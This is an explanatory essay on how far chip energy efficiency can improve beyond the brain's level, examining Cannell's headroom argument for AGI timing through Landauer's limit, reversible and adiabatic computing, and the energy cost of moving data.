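# How far chips can improve beyond brain-level hardware, and what that implies for the timing of AGI

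## The headroom argument and the quantities it compares

A computer chip turns some electrical energy into heat with every operation. Its energy efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule, which is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Physics sets a minimum for the heat each operation releases, and present chips release far more than that, so engineers still have room to improve them. The human brain also processes information and gives off heat, so the same scale applies to it.

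How close the brain is to the practical limits of hardware efficiency matters to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. If chips can become vastly more efficient than a brain, the first AGI could later move to far better hardware than it started on. If the brain is close to the best that practical machines can do, most hardware progress will already have happened by the time AGI appears. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out these two possibilities and argues that the brain is close to the limit.

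### Cannell's argument

The argument runs as follows. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten.

1. AGI becomes feasible when hardware reaches brain parity, the point at which it performs as many operations per joule as the brain does.
2. Conventional hardware has a practical ceiling on energy efficiency, and chipmakers keep improving their products until they come close to it.
3. The hardware improvement still to come after AGI therefore equals the factor between the brain and the ceiling.
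4. If that factor is about six OOM, hardware can become about a million times more efficient after brain parity. Cannell puts this at perhaps two decades of progress at current rates. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the design of better AI systems, could squeeze those decades into a much shorter time.
5. If the factor is small, reaching brain parity already uses up most of the available improvement. AGI then becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's Law, and little hardware gain follows.
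6. The brain is in fact near the ceiling, probably within an OOM or so for a machine of its size.

Cannell supports the opening premise by observing that people define AGI, explicitly or implicitly, in terms of parity with the brain. This is true of what an AGI can do, but less clearly true of the energy it uses, since a machine could match a human worker while using a hundred times the power. Cannell himself estimates that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could already run brain-sized agents on GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work) at about 1,000 watts each, compared with about 10 watts for a brain.

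The ceiling in the second premise applies to what Cannell calls "non-exotic, irreversible computers". A conventional, or irreversible, chip turns the energy that represents each bit into heat when the bit changes. Reversible computing would recover most of that energy, and a mature version would escape the ceiling. Cannell's "end of Moore's Law" therefore covers only irreversible computers, though nearly all present computers are of this kind.

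The argument bears on three separate questions, though it does not support answers to all of them equally well: when AGI will arrive, how much hardware will improve afterwards, and how fast AI will then advance. Cannell gives an order of events but no date for AGI. If the brain is efficient, AGI comes late in the history of chip improvement, but that history could have ten years left or sixty. If the brain is inefficient, he expects the date to depend less on Moore's Law and AGI to come well before any slowdown.

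The room for hardware to improve after AGI equals the distance between the brain and the ceiling only if AGI first runs on chips as efficient as the brain. If researchers build AGI sooner, on chips a hundred times less efficient than a brain, those chips can still improve a hundredfold before they match the brain, and then by whatever margin remains between the brain and the ceiling. Hardware could therefore improve a hundredfold after AGI even if the brain were at the ceiling.

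Applying the headroom argument to takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, also requires assuming that gains in hardware efficiency drive it. AI developers can also write better algorithms or buy more chips, and Cannell says he does not directly address software efficiency. Limited headroom therefore closes only one route to a hard takeoff, which would last days to months. Large headroom would not be enough to produce one, because chipmakers would also have to design, manufacture and install several generations of hardware in that time.

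### Operations, joules and transistors

Most of the computation in AI programs consists of multiplying and adding numbers. Each such step on a number with a fractional part is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FP16 operations use 16-bit numbers, while FP4 operations use 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less energy to process. Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP per joule, written FLOP/J. Manufacturers more often quote operations per second per watt, which is the same quantity because a watt is one joule per second. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's H100 chip at up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16. At that rate, one operation uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule.

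Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). A transistor is an electrical switch, and a handful of them make a logic gate, which computes a simple function such as AND. A CMOS gate uses two kinds of transistor. One kind connects the output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground, but they never drive the output at the same time, so apart from small leaks, current flows only when the output changes. Older circuits drew power even while holding a value. The move to CMOS cut the power that a computation consumed by a factor of more than 30, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Each time a gate switches, it uses energy roughly equal to the capacitance of the gate and its wires (how much charge they hold per volt) multiplied by the square of the supply voltage.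 Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage was for decades the most effective way to save energy.

### Moore's Law, Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

Cannell uses "Moore's Law" for hardware progress in general, but strictly it concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number giving the lowest cost per component was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, show that transistor counts on microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. They add that Moore never made the popular claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months.

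A transistor count doesn't show how much power each transistor draws. Dennard scaling, described in a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues, explains how that power falls as transistors shrink. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation, and lower the voltage by the same factor, capacitance falls by κ and the square of the voltage by κ². The energy of each switch therefore falls by κ³, or about 2.7. The transistors also switch κ times faster, so the power each one draws falls by only κ². Since κ² times as many now fit on the same area, the power per square millimetre stays constant. Each generation therefore brought about twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times faster, without producing more heat.

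Leakage ended the steady lowering of chip voltages. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height engineers express as a threshold voltage. At any temperature above absolute zero, some electrons have more energy than average, and a few cross the barrier even when the switch is off. According to the National Research Council, this leakage grows about tenfold for each 100 millivolts by which the threshold drops. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, the loss was too small to matter. In the early 2000s, in the chip generations labelled 130 and 90 nanometres, leakage grew large enough to affect the power of the whole chip. Designers then almost stopped lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage up, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two.

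When the voltage can no longer be lowered, a shrink reduces the energy of a switch only by a factor of κ. A chip with twice as many transistors then gives off 1.4 times as much heat at the old clock speed, and twice as much at a clock speed 1.4 times higher. Moore's Law could continue, but designers could no longer run all the new transistors at full speed without using more power.

Energy became the binding constraint because operations per second equal watts multiplied by operations per joule, and cooling limits the watts. While chips were still well below that limit, designers could make them faster by using more power. Compared with the older i486 in the same manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 ran about 6 times faster but used 23 times the power, or about 4 times the energy per instruction. The Council puts the limit of air cooling at around 130 watts per processor. Liquid cooling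 has since raised the limit, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts a current AI chip at around 1,000 watts, an increase of less than one OOM. Once power stops rising, a single chip can get faster only by doing more operations per joule.

Energy efficiency limits what one chip can do mainly because the chip has to shed heat. The price of electricity is a weaker constraint. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that energy costs are small compared with hardware costs, and that an operator who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

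Koomey's law is the historical trend in the energy efficiency of computing. Koomey and colleagues measured efficiency in computations per kilowatt-hour, with each machine at full load, and their series starts with the vacuum-tube computer ENIAC in 1946, well before chips existed. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era. The trend therefore does not depend on any one technology, and a slowdown in Moore's Law need not slow it by the same amount. Better circuit designs and more specialised processors also raise operations per joule.

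### How fast efficiency has improved

Koomey and colleagues found that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, but the improvement slowed after 2000. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports a doubling time of 2.6 years for the period after 2000. He attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, and newer data from the chipmaker AMD, for 2008 to 2016, fell almost exactly on the slower trend line. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years since. The earlier pace multiplies efficiency by about 100 in a decade, and the later pace by about 13.

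Supercomputers have improved slightly faster. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, a study of machines from 2008 to 2023, found that their maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years.

Published estimates of how quickly AI chips become more energy-efficient disagree. An earlier Epoch AI study of hardware trends found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for GPUs made for machine learning. In 2024 Epoch AI reported growth of 40 percent a year for leading chips, with a doubling every 2 years. Its 2026 overview gives both growth of roughly 40 percent a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which are inconsistent because 40 percent annual growth doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, which works out to a doubling every 2.5 years. Two chips are thin evidence,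 but this result falls within the 2-to-3-year range of the other estimates. A doubling time of 2.7 years, equivalent to growth of 29 percent a year, is a reasonable middle value, with 2 years as the fast case.

Part of the past gain also came from using fewer bits per number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A trend that mixes number formats therefore overstates how fast the underlying circuits have improved.

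A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, so Cannell's two decades would require efficiency to double every year. None of the measured trends is that fast. A millionfold gain would take 30 years at the pace before 2000, 40 years at a doubling time of 2 years, and about 54 years at 2.7 years. Cannell gives no doubling time for his figure. On energy efficiency alone, it is too short by a factor of two or more, and an intelligence explosion would have to compress correspondingly more years of ordinary progress.

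### Chip, brain and ceiling

The argument compares three efficiencies: that of a present chip, that of the brain, and the ceiling for conventional hardware. Simple arithmetic ties together the factors between them:

**chip-to-ceiling factor = chip-to-brain factor × brain-to-ceiling factor**

The chip-to-brain factor is the improvement chips need to reach brain parity. The brain-to-ceiling factor is the improvement left after that, and the chip-to-ceiling factor is the total headroom. The first two factors multiply to give the third, or add if they are measured in orders of magnitude (OOM).

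Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the ceiling is 10,000 times the efficiency of present chips and that efficiency doubles every two years until chips reach it.

| | Chip to brain | Brain to ceiling | Chip to ceiling | Years to brain parity | Years from parity to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain near the ceiling | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 20 | 7 |
| Brain far below the ceiling | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 20 |

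Chips are equally far from the ceiling in both rows and reach it after 27 years. The rows differ only in where they place the brain. In the upper row, a present chip uses 10,000 times as much energy as it must, while the brain is within a factor of ten of the best possible machine. Showing that chips are very inefficient therefore does not answer Cannell's argument. Nor would proving that the brain is near its limits show that chips are about to stop improving.

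The identity also rules out some combinations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the CMOS ceiling is only about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. If the brain were a million times less efficient than that ceiling, 2023 chips would already be about 5,000 times more efficient than the brain, whereas Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 30 times less energy than a GPU for similar throughput. Expecting a millionfold improvement after brain parity therefore requires assuming either a far higher ceiling than Ho and colleagues estimate or a far less efficient brain than Cannell does.

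An estimate of headroom depends on its starting point and on the limit it assumes. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers that use electrons for switching could in theory become 10¹¹ times more efficient than the machines of the day. Koomey and colleagues calculate that engineers had since achieved a factor of about 4 × 10⁴, which left a factor of about 2.5 million. That remaining factor is more than 10,000 times the headroom that Ho and colleagues find, mostly because they estimated what CMOS chips could reach rather than what physics permits.

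The brain-to-ceiling factor can also be less than one. The brain is not made of CMOS, so its efficiency could exceed the CMOS ceiling. In that case, conventional chips would stop improving before they matched the brain's efficiency, and on Cannell's opening premise AGI would not be possible until another kind of hardware was developed.

All three efficiencies have to count the same kind of operation, which is hardest to do for the brain. A chip's data sheet lists its operations per joule at a stated precision, but for the brain, researchers must decide how many operations to count for the signals that pass between its cells. If one researcher counts ten times as many operations as another, and both assume the brain uses 10 watts, the first will estimate that the brain is ten times more efficient. The chip-to-brain factor is then ten times larger, and the brain-to-ceiling factor ten times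 smaller. At a doubling time of 2.7 years, this moves brain parity about nine years later and shortens the period of improvement after it by the same nine years.

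## The least energy a logic operation can use

Any estimate of how far conventional chips can improve starts from the least energy one logic operation can use. Thermodynamics sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, for operations that discard information. A reliable switch has to handle far more energy than this, and Cannell and his critics disagree about whether it must turn all of that energy into heat.

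### The Landauer limit

A computer has to release heat when it discards information. Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued this using a simple model of a particle that can rest in either of two valleys separated by a hill. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. A reset operation has to leave the particle in the right valley, whichever valley it started in.

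Someone who knew that the particle was on the left could push it over the hill and recover the energy as it rolled down the other side, so the move would use no energy overall. But computer circuits apply the same push whatever the data are. Landauer shows that without friction no single push can work for both starting positions. If one did, the process run backwards in time would take a particle at rest on the right to two different places, which the laws of mechanics forbid. Friction makes the reset easy, because it brings the particle to rest on the right in either case, but it also produces heat.

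The minimum amount of heat follows from entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in:

1. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Before the reset, the bit could be 0 or 1, so W is 2. Afterwards W is 1. The bit's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
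4. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by k ln 2 takes kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Resetting n bits reduces 2ⁿ possible states to one and takes at least n times kT ln 2. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012. One FP16 operation on Nvidia's H100 uses about 250 million times kT ln 2, though it also switches thousands of transistors.

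The limit covers every operation that merges two logical states into one, including most ordinary logic. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the other three input pairs all give 0. If the inputs are random, they carry two bits of information and the output carries about 0.81. A circuit that then discards the inputs has lost about 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

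Ordinary computers often use this energy needlessly. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, distinguishes between erasing random data and erasing data whose value is fixed. Erasing a random bit moves entropy into the surroundings and can leave total entropy unchanged. A bit whose value is determined by the program and its input has no entropy to lose, so the heat released by erasing it is wasted. Most bits in a running computer are determined this way. Bennett concludes that programmers can rewrite any deterministic computation so that it never erases these bits, provided the machine keeps a copy of its input.

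Some philosophers of physics reject the principle or consider it trivial. One of them, John Norton, sets out the standard derivation in his critical essay *Hot Mess*. Bennett thinks the strongest objection is one Norton raised with John Earman, that the principle is not independent of the second law. Bennett agrees that it is in a sense a restatement of that law. This makes little difference when estimating the limits of chips, because the second law alone gives the minimum.

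### Why a reliable bit needs more energy

A computer also has to keep bits from changing by accident. Heat jiggles every particle, and occasionally gives one enough energy to end in the wrong state. If an energy E separates the right state from the wrong one, the probability of an error at each switch is about exp(−E/kT). At room temperature, each extra 0.06 eV in E makes errors about ten times rarer.

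| Bit energy | Multiple of kT at 300 K | Chance of error per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.1 eV | 3.9 | 2% |
| 0.5 eV | 19 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 eV | 39 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1.5 eV | 58 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

In the table, kT ln 2 is the energy that separates a bit's two states. A bit with that separation is wrong half the time and therefore useless. In Landauer's argument, kT ln 2 is instead the heat a machine releases when it discards a bit. Much of the later dispute is about whether these two quantities have to be equal.

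In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell considers a GPU with about 10¹⁰ transistors. Half of them switch in each cycle, and at 10⁹ cycles per second that makes 5 × 10¹⁸ switches per second. He estimates that if each transistor moved a single electron at 1 volt, giving each bit an energy of 1 eV, the GPU would make about two logic errors per month.

His estimate uses an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ for a 1 eV bit, but the formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ at 300 kelvins, about 160 million times higher. At that rate, the chip would make around 80 errors per second. At 75 °C, a realistic temperature for a working GPU, it would make about 17,000.

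The mistake changes the energy estimate very little. The error rate falls exponentially as the energy per bit rises, so about 1.5 eV is enough to bring it down to 10⁻²⁵ at room temperature. That is 50 percent more than Cannell assumed, or less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. His claim about reliability holds if 1.5 eV replaces 1 eV, and the correction is far too small to affect an argument about whether chips have one order of magnitude of headroom or six.

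Signals in practical chips carry much more energy, because a CMOS gate moves many electrons and also has to charge the wires connected to it. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the typical signal energy stops falling at around 1,250 eV by about 2030.

### Whether the machine has to lose that energy

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, LessWrong user DaemonicSigil (2023) argues that a machine only has to dissipate kT ln 2 when it erases a bit, however reliable the bit is. The machine needs a large energy to keep the bit stable, but it can recover most of that energy afterwards. On this view, Cannell's figure of 1 eV is about 50 times the thermodynamic minimum. DaemonicSigil adds that Cannell took the figure from a passage in which Frank temporarily assumes that all the bit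 energy turns into heat, and that Frank drops this assumption in the paper's next section.

Landauer's two valleys show how a machine could do this. Suppose the particle is equally likely to be in either valley and the machine wants to reset it to 0. The machine lowers the hill, so that the particle can move between the valleys, and then slowly raises the floor of the 1 valley to a height E. As the floor rises, the particle spends less and less of its time there, and the machine does work only while it is lifting the particle. When the floor is at height ε, the particle is in the raised valley with probability 1/(1 + exp(ε/kT)). Adding up the work over the whole rise gives

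**work = kT [ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−E/kT))]**

For E = 1 eV, the second term is about 10⁻¹⁷, so the work is almost exactly kT ln 2. The machine then puts the hill back and lowers the empty valley, which takes almost no work. The chance that the particle is still in the wrong valley is about exp(−E/kT), as in the table. The bit is therefore as reliable as a 1 eV bit should be, but resetting it released only 0.018 eV of heat.

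This result holds only if the floor rises slowly enough for the particle to keep adjusting, and a faster reset releases more heat. The equipment that moves the hill and the valley also uses energy, which the calculation leaves out. According to *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), reliable erasure takes far more energy than the Landauer limit when the driving sequence is the same forwards and backwards in time, and the energy required grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. The paper therefore recommends sequences that differ in the two directions. The reset described above uses such a sequence, because the machine lowers the hill before it raises the valley and puts the hill back before it lowers the valley again.

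Cannell replied that his limit applied only to conventional computers, which lose the entire bit energy. When a CMOS gate switches from 1 to 0, its stored charge drains to ground, and the circuit cannot recover it. Cannell also cited Victor Zhirnov, Ralph Cavin and their colleagues, who estimated the smallest workable energies for electronic switches. He summarised Cavin's result as about 1 eV, while a later comment under the post gives 0.5 eV for interconnect (the wires that carry signals) and 1.7 eV for memory.

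Cannell and DaemonicSigil agree that conventional machines built with current technology have to use about 1 eV per reliable bit, but they disagree about what physics permits. Cannell says a machine could reach kT ln 2 only if it took almost unlimited time or accepted a 50 percent error rate. He is right that faster operation uses more energy. But the calculation above does not support his claim about errors, since driving the operation slowly gives very low error rates with almost no extra heat. DaemonicSigil has the better argument about physics, though Cannell's figure of about 1 eV is a reasonable minimum for the machines he meant to describe.

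### Thermodynamic limits and engineering limits

The Landauer limit is thermodynamic, which means it follows from the laws of physics and holds for every possible machine. The rule that a chip loses its whole signal energy at every switch is an engineering limit. It follows from the way CMOS circuits work, so it holds for that kind of machine, given what people know how to build.

DaemonicSigil's broader complaint is that Cannell presented an engineering limit as if it were a thermodynamic one. People treat the second law as almost certain, so a claim that the brain is near "thermodynamic limits" sounds close to a proof that nobody can do much better. If the claim depends on superconducting wires being impractical, it holds only if no one ever makes them practical or finds a substitute. One commenter made a similar point about Cannell's wording, and Cannell agreed that he should at least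 write "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell did not accept that this weakened his argument. He compared himself to someone calculating whether an upcoming nuclear test will ignite the atmosphere, who does not need to show that no future technology could ever do so. The comparison works for forecasts about the next few generations of chips, which manufacturers will almost certainly build from conventional CMOS. It works less well for the period after AGI, because his claim that little hardware improvement will follow AGI requires reversible machines to stay impractical even when AI systems are helping to design them.

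The factor of 50 also understates the gap between the two kinds of limit. A practical gate that loses about 1,250 eV per switch loses roughly 70,000 times the Landauer limit. A circuit that could recover its signal energy would therefore save far more than the small surplus needed for reliability. It could even lose less than kT ln 2 per operation, because the Landauer limit applies only when a machine discards information.

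### How reversible logic works

Reversible computing combines a way of computing without discarding information with a way of switching circuits without wasting the charge stored in them.

Landauer described a gate of the first type. It has three inputs, p, q and r, and passes p and q through unchanged. It flips r if p and q are both 1, and otherwise leaves r unchanged. When r starts at 0, the third output is p AND q, so the gate performs ordinary logic. Its outputs also determine its inputs, so it erases nothing. Landauer nevertheless thought a machine made of such gates would be useless, because it would need a fresh 0 for every AND operation and would fill up with intermediate results.

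In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them. He pointed out that a machine's record of its intermediate steps is related to other data the machine still holds, so it is not random. The machine can therefore compute forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and run backwards until the record is gone, leaving only the input and the answer. Copying into blank memory is itself reversible. This method requires doing the computation roughly twice.

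Adiabatic switching is the name for charging and discharging a circuit gradually. A conventional gate connects its output suddenly to a supply at a fixed voltage V. If the output and its wires have capacitance C, each switch turns half of CV² into heat in the resistance of the transistor. An adiabatic gate instead raises the supply voltage smoothly over a time t. A steady current of CV/t then flows through the resistance R, and the heat it produces is

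**heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²**

Doubling the ramp time halves the heat. If the ramp lasts 100 times as long as RC, the circuit's natural charging time, the gate loses one-fiftieth as much energy as a conventional gate. The charge later flows back to the power supply, which has to store its energy and reuse it. A resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth between an electric and a magnetic field, can do this.

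The two methods depend on each other. A circuit can drain a wire gradually only if the supply voltage starts at the same level as the wire, so some other signal must still record whether the wire is high or low. If the circuit has discarded that information, it has to connect the wire to a fixed voltage, and the charge drains suddenly. Frank and Edwards therefore derive the need for reversible logic from the requirement to eliminate every sudden discharge.

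### What it costs in speed and area

Slower switching reduces the losses only up to a point, because transistors also leak current. As an operation takes longer, the heat from switching falls but the heat from leakage rises, and the total is lowest when the two are equal. Designers can reduce leakage with better transistors or by cooling the chip to very low temperatures, but refrigeration also uses energy.

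Reversible circuits also take more space, because they need extra gates and wires to preserve information, and room for a resonator. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) say that adiabatic logic involves a trade-off between speed and energy and typically needs considerable extra circuitry. They say these problems had kept it out of wide use, although engineers had known about it for more than 20 years.

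Slow gates can still be worthwhile in a chip that would overheat if all its transistors ran at full speed. Frank and Edwards modelled how many switches per second a given chip area could perform within a fixed power limit, using the chip technologies planned for 2022 to 2037. At standard voltages, adiabatic circuits performed up to 21 times as many switches as conventional ones. The advantage reached about 100 times when each design ran at its best voltage, and about 400 times when both ran at the same voltage near the transistor's threshold.

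These are upper estimates, because the model leaves out one source of leakage and the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. Frank and Edwards call the results preliminary. The largest gains also appear at very low power. Halving the speed of a conventional gate halves its power, but halving the speed of an adiabatic gate cuts its power to a quarter, because each operation also loses half as much energy. The advantage of adiabatic logic therefore shrinks as the chip runs faster. The factor of 21 applies at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, and a current AI chip gives off hundreds of times that.

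To do the same work, an operator would therefore need many more chips or chips with many more layers. Ostrovsky found that AI hardware costs much more than the electricity it uses, so few buyers today would buy extra hardware to save energy. Frank and Edwards expect transistors to get cheaper while the energy of each switch stops falling, which would make that choice more attractive.

### Why physicists and engineers doubt it

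David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that reversible logic saves energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he argues that reusing a reversible computer requires returning it to its initial state. That means erasing the old input and everything the computer stored along the way, which would cancel the savings. He adds that statistical physicists now pay little attention to the subject because they regard it as a non-starter.

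Bennett's method answers most of this objection, since running the computation backwards clears the intermediate results without erasing them. Wolpert is right that the input must still be erased, and so must the answer once nobody needs it. The saving depends on the task. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications, but the inputs and the result together contain only three million numbers. A reversible machine would have to erase those three million, while an ordinary one discards a billion intermediate products. The saving could disappear for a short calculation on a large input.

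Markov objects on practical grounds that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Sending a signal along a wire is logically reversible but still uses energy, so making the logic reversible would not reduce that loss. This is a good argument against adding reversible gates to an otherwise conventional chip, but it has less force against adiabatic circuits, which charge the wires gradually too.

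Cannell has his own doubts about reversible machines. In the exchange with DaemonicSigil, he argues that they tend to be physically large and that heat and stray radiation would easily disturb them, so the most efficient ones might work well only far from Earth. He also observed in 2023 that hardly anyone was working on the problem.

### What hardware has shown by 2026

Experimental circuits have used less energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Markov describes superconducting circuits that did this at about 4 kelvins, but he says they apparently don't scale to large sizes and are no more practical than other superconducting circuits. They support the physical theory but don't offer a replacement for present chips.

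Frank's group at Sandia designed adiabatic shift registers, simple circuits that pass bits along a chain, in ordinary CMOS for two older manufacturing processes of 350 and 180 nanometres. In simulations with a realistic wiring load on every connection, the losses fell to a few attojoules, or tens of eV, per transistor per cycle. The group sent a test chip for manufacture in August 2020. The group also designed a resonator that lost only about 0.2 percent of its stored energy per cycle in a simulation with a simplified load. Frank and Edwards list a working prototype of the resonator among the steps still to come.

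Vaire Computing, a British start-up, has since put logic and a resonator on the same chip. Its first chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometre CMOS process. Vaire co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that her team concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, using unoptimised shift registers and adders. *Fortune* reported in May 2025 that Vaire expected its technology to halve the electricity that many computations use, based on initial tests that nobody had independently verified (Kahn, 2025).

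The measured saving was smaller. In Vaire's August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30 percent less energy than a traditional chip doing the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an improvement factor of 1.77, which would be a saving of about 44 percent, although the factor appears as "177 fold" in a heading on the page. The 30 and 44 percent figures may describe different parts of the chip, since Vaire tested a bank of capacitors as well as an adder.

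In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank calls Ice River the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonant supply, and explains that neither part can reuse much energy without the other. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, considers Vaire much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. The field is small, and Frank and Edwards name both DeBenedictis and Earley among their collaborators. Shrivastava, who is also quoted in the article, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic computing is slow.

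A saving of 30 percent makes a chip about 1.4 times as efficient, which conventional chips achieve in about 17 months if their efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. Ice River shows that a CMOS chip can recover some of its signal energy and save energy overall, even after counting what the resonator uses. It gives little support to the hundredfold gains in Frank and Edwards's model, and a comparison in a 22-nanometre process does not show that a reversible chip could compete with the best AI hardware. Earley says that Vaire's second chip will focus on the logic and aim for competitive power, performance and area.

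## The energy cost of moving data

Much of a chip's energy now goes to sending signals along the wires between logic gates. Cannell argues that this energy is already close to its minimum. If he is right, smaller and better transistors will save little energy, and chips can improve less than a study of transistors alone would suggest. His critics reply that physics sets no such minimum, and that wires use so much energy only because transistors need a far higher voltage than the wires do.

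### Why wires use energy

A gate sends a bit by connecting one end of a wire either to the power supply or to ground. The whole wire settles at that voltage, and transistors at the other end switch on or off accordingly. The wire and the metal around it also form a capacitor, so charge has to flow in or out each time the voltage changes. In a conventional circuit, each change releases

**heat = ½ × c × L × V²**

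where c is the capacitance per unit length, L the length of the wire and V the voltage. Doubling the length doubles the heat, and doubling the voltage quadruples it. The wire's resistance does not appear in the formula, because a more resistive wire charges more slowly but releases the same amount of heat. If two successive bits are the same, the voltage stays where it is and the wire releases almost nothing. Random data change the voltage half the time, so the average heat per bit is half of the figure above.

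Wires on present chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Ho and colleagues found roughly the same value in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Capacitance per unit length depends mainly on the proportions of the wiring and hardly at all on its size, because a thinner wire has less surface but sits closer to its neighbours, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Transistors, by contrast, use less energy as they shrink. A chip with more transistors also needs more wire, and modern chips contain kilometres of it. The wires' share of the energy has therefore grown. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires took about half of the energy a processor used for switching, and they think wires now probably take most of it.

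Engineers have three ways to reduce the capacitance, and each has a drawback:

- **Better insulation.** Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator between wires, raises their capacitance about fourfold compared with empty space, so a better material can save at most a factor of four. Many of the candidates are too brittle to survive chip manufacture.
- **Thinner wires.** Making a wire thinner without moving its neighbours closer lowers its capacitance, but raises its resistance by more, so signals take longer to arrive.
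- **Wider spacing.** This makes the chip larger and its wires longer. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100.

The 2022 industry roadmap forecasts no fall in capacitance per unit length over the following 15 years.

### What it costs to move a bit

Ho and colleagues collected typical figures for the energy modern processors use. The table gives them in femtojoules (fJ), or quadrillionths of a joule. DRAM is the main memory, which sits on separate chips beside the processor.

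| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one CMOS gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
| One FP16 operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 fJ |

The formula for wires gives a similar figure for the energy needed to send a bit across a chip. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so it would be about 28 millimetres wide if it were square. At 0.7 volts, a typical supply voltage, each change on a wire of that length releases about 1,400 fJ. Random data changes the wire on about half of the bits, so it would use about 700 fJ per bit, close to the 600 fJ in the table.

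Moving one 16-bit number across the chip takes as much energy as 64 FP16 operations, and fetching one from DRAM takes the energy of about 530. A processor that fetched new numbers for every operation would use nearly all its energy moving data.

AI chips save most of this energy by using each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, for example, takes a billion individual multiplications but involves only three million numbers, counting the result. If each number travels between DRAM and the processor once, moving them takes about 240 fJ per multiplication. That is still more than the 150 fJ for the arithmetic, and it leaves out movement within the chip.

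Many programs have fewer chances to reuse data. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) reports that most applications on ordinary processors use more energy in the memory system than in the processor. More specialised arithmetic circuits therefore save a lot of energy only when the memory is mostly idle.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell applies the same reasoning to a brain-sized neural network. He assumes that the network's connection strengths take up 10¹⁵ bits and that memory lies about 3 centimetres from the processor. At 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, reading all the connection strengths once takes about 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. Running many copies of the network together reduces the power needed per copy, because the chips can use each value they fetch for every copy. With 1,000 copies, the power falls to 300 watts each.

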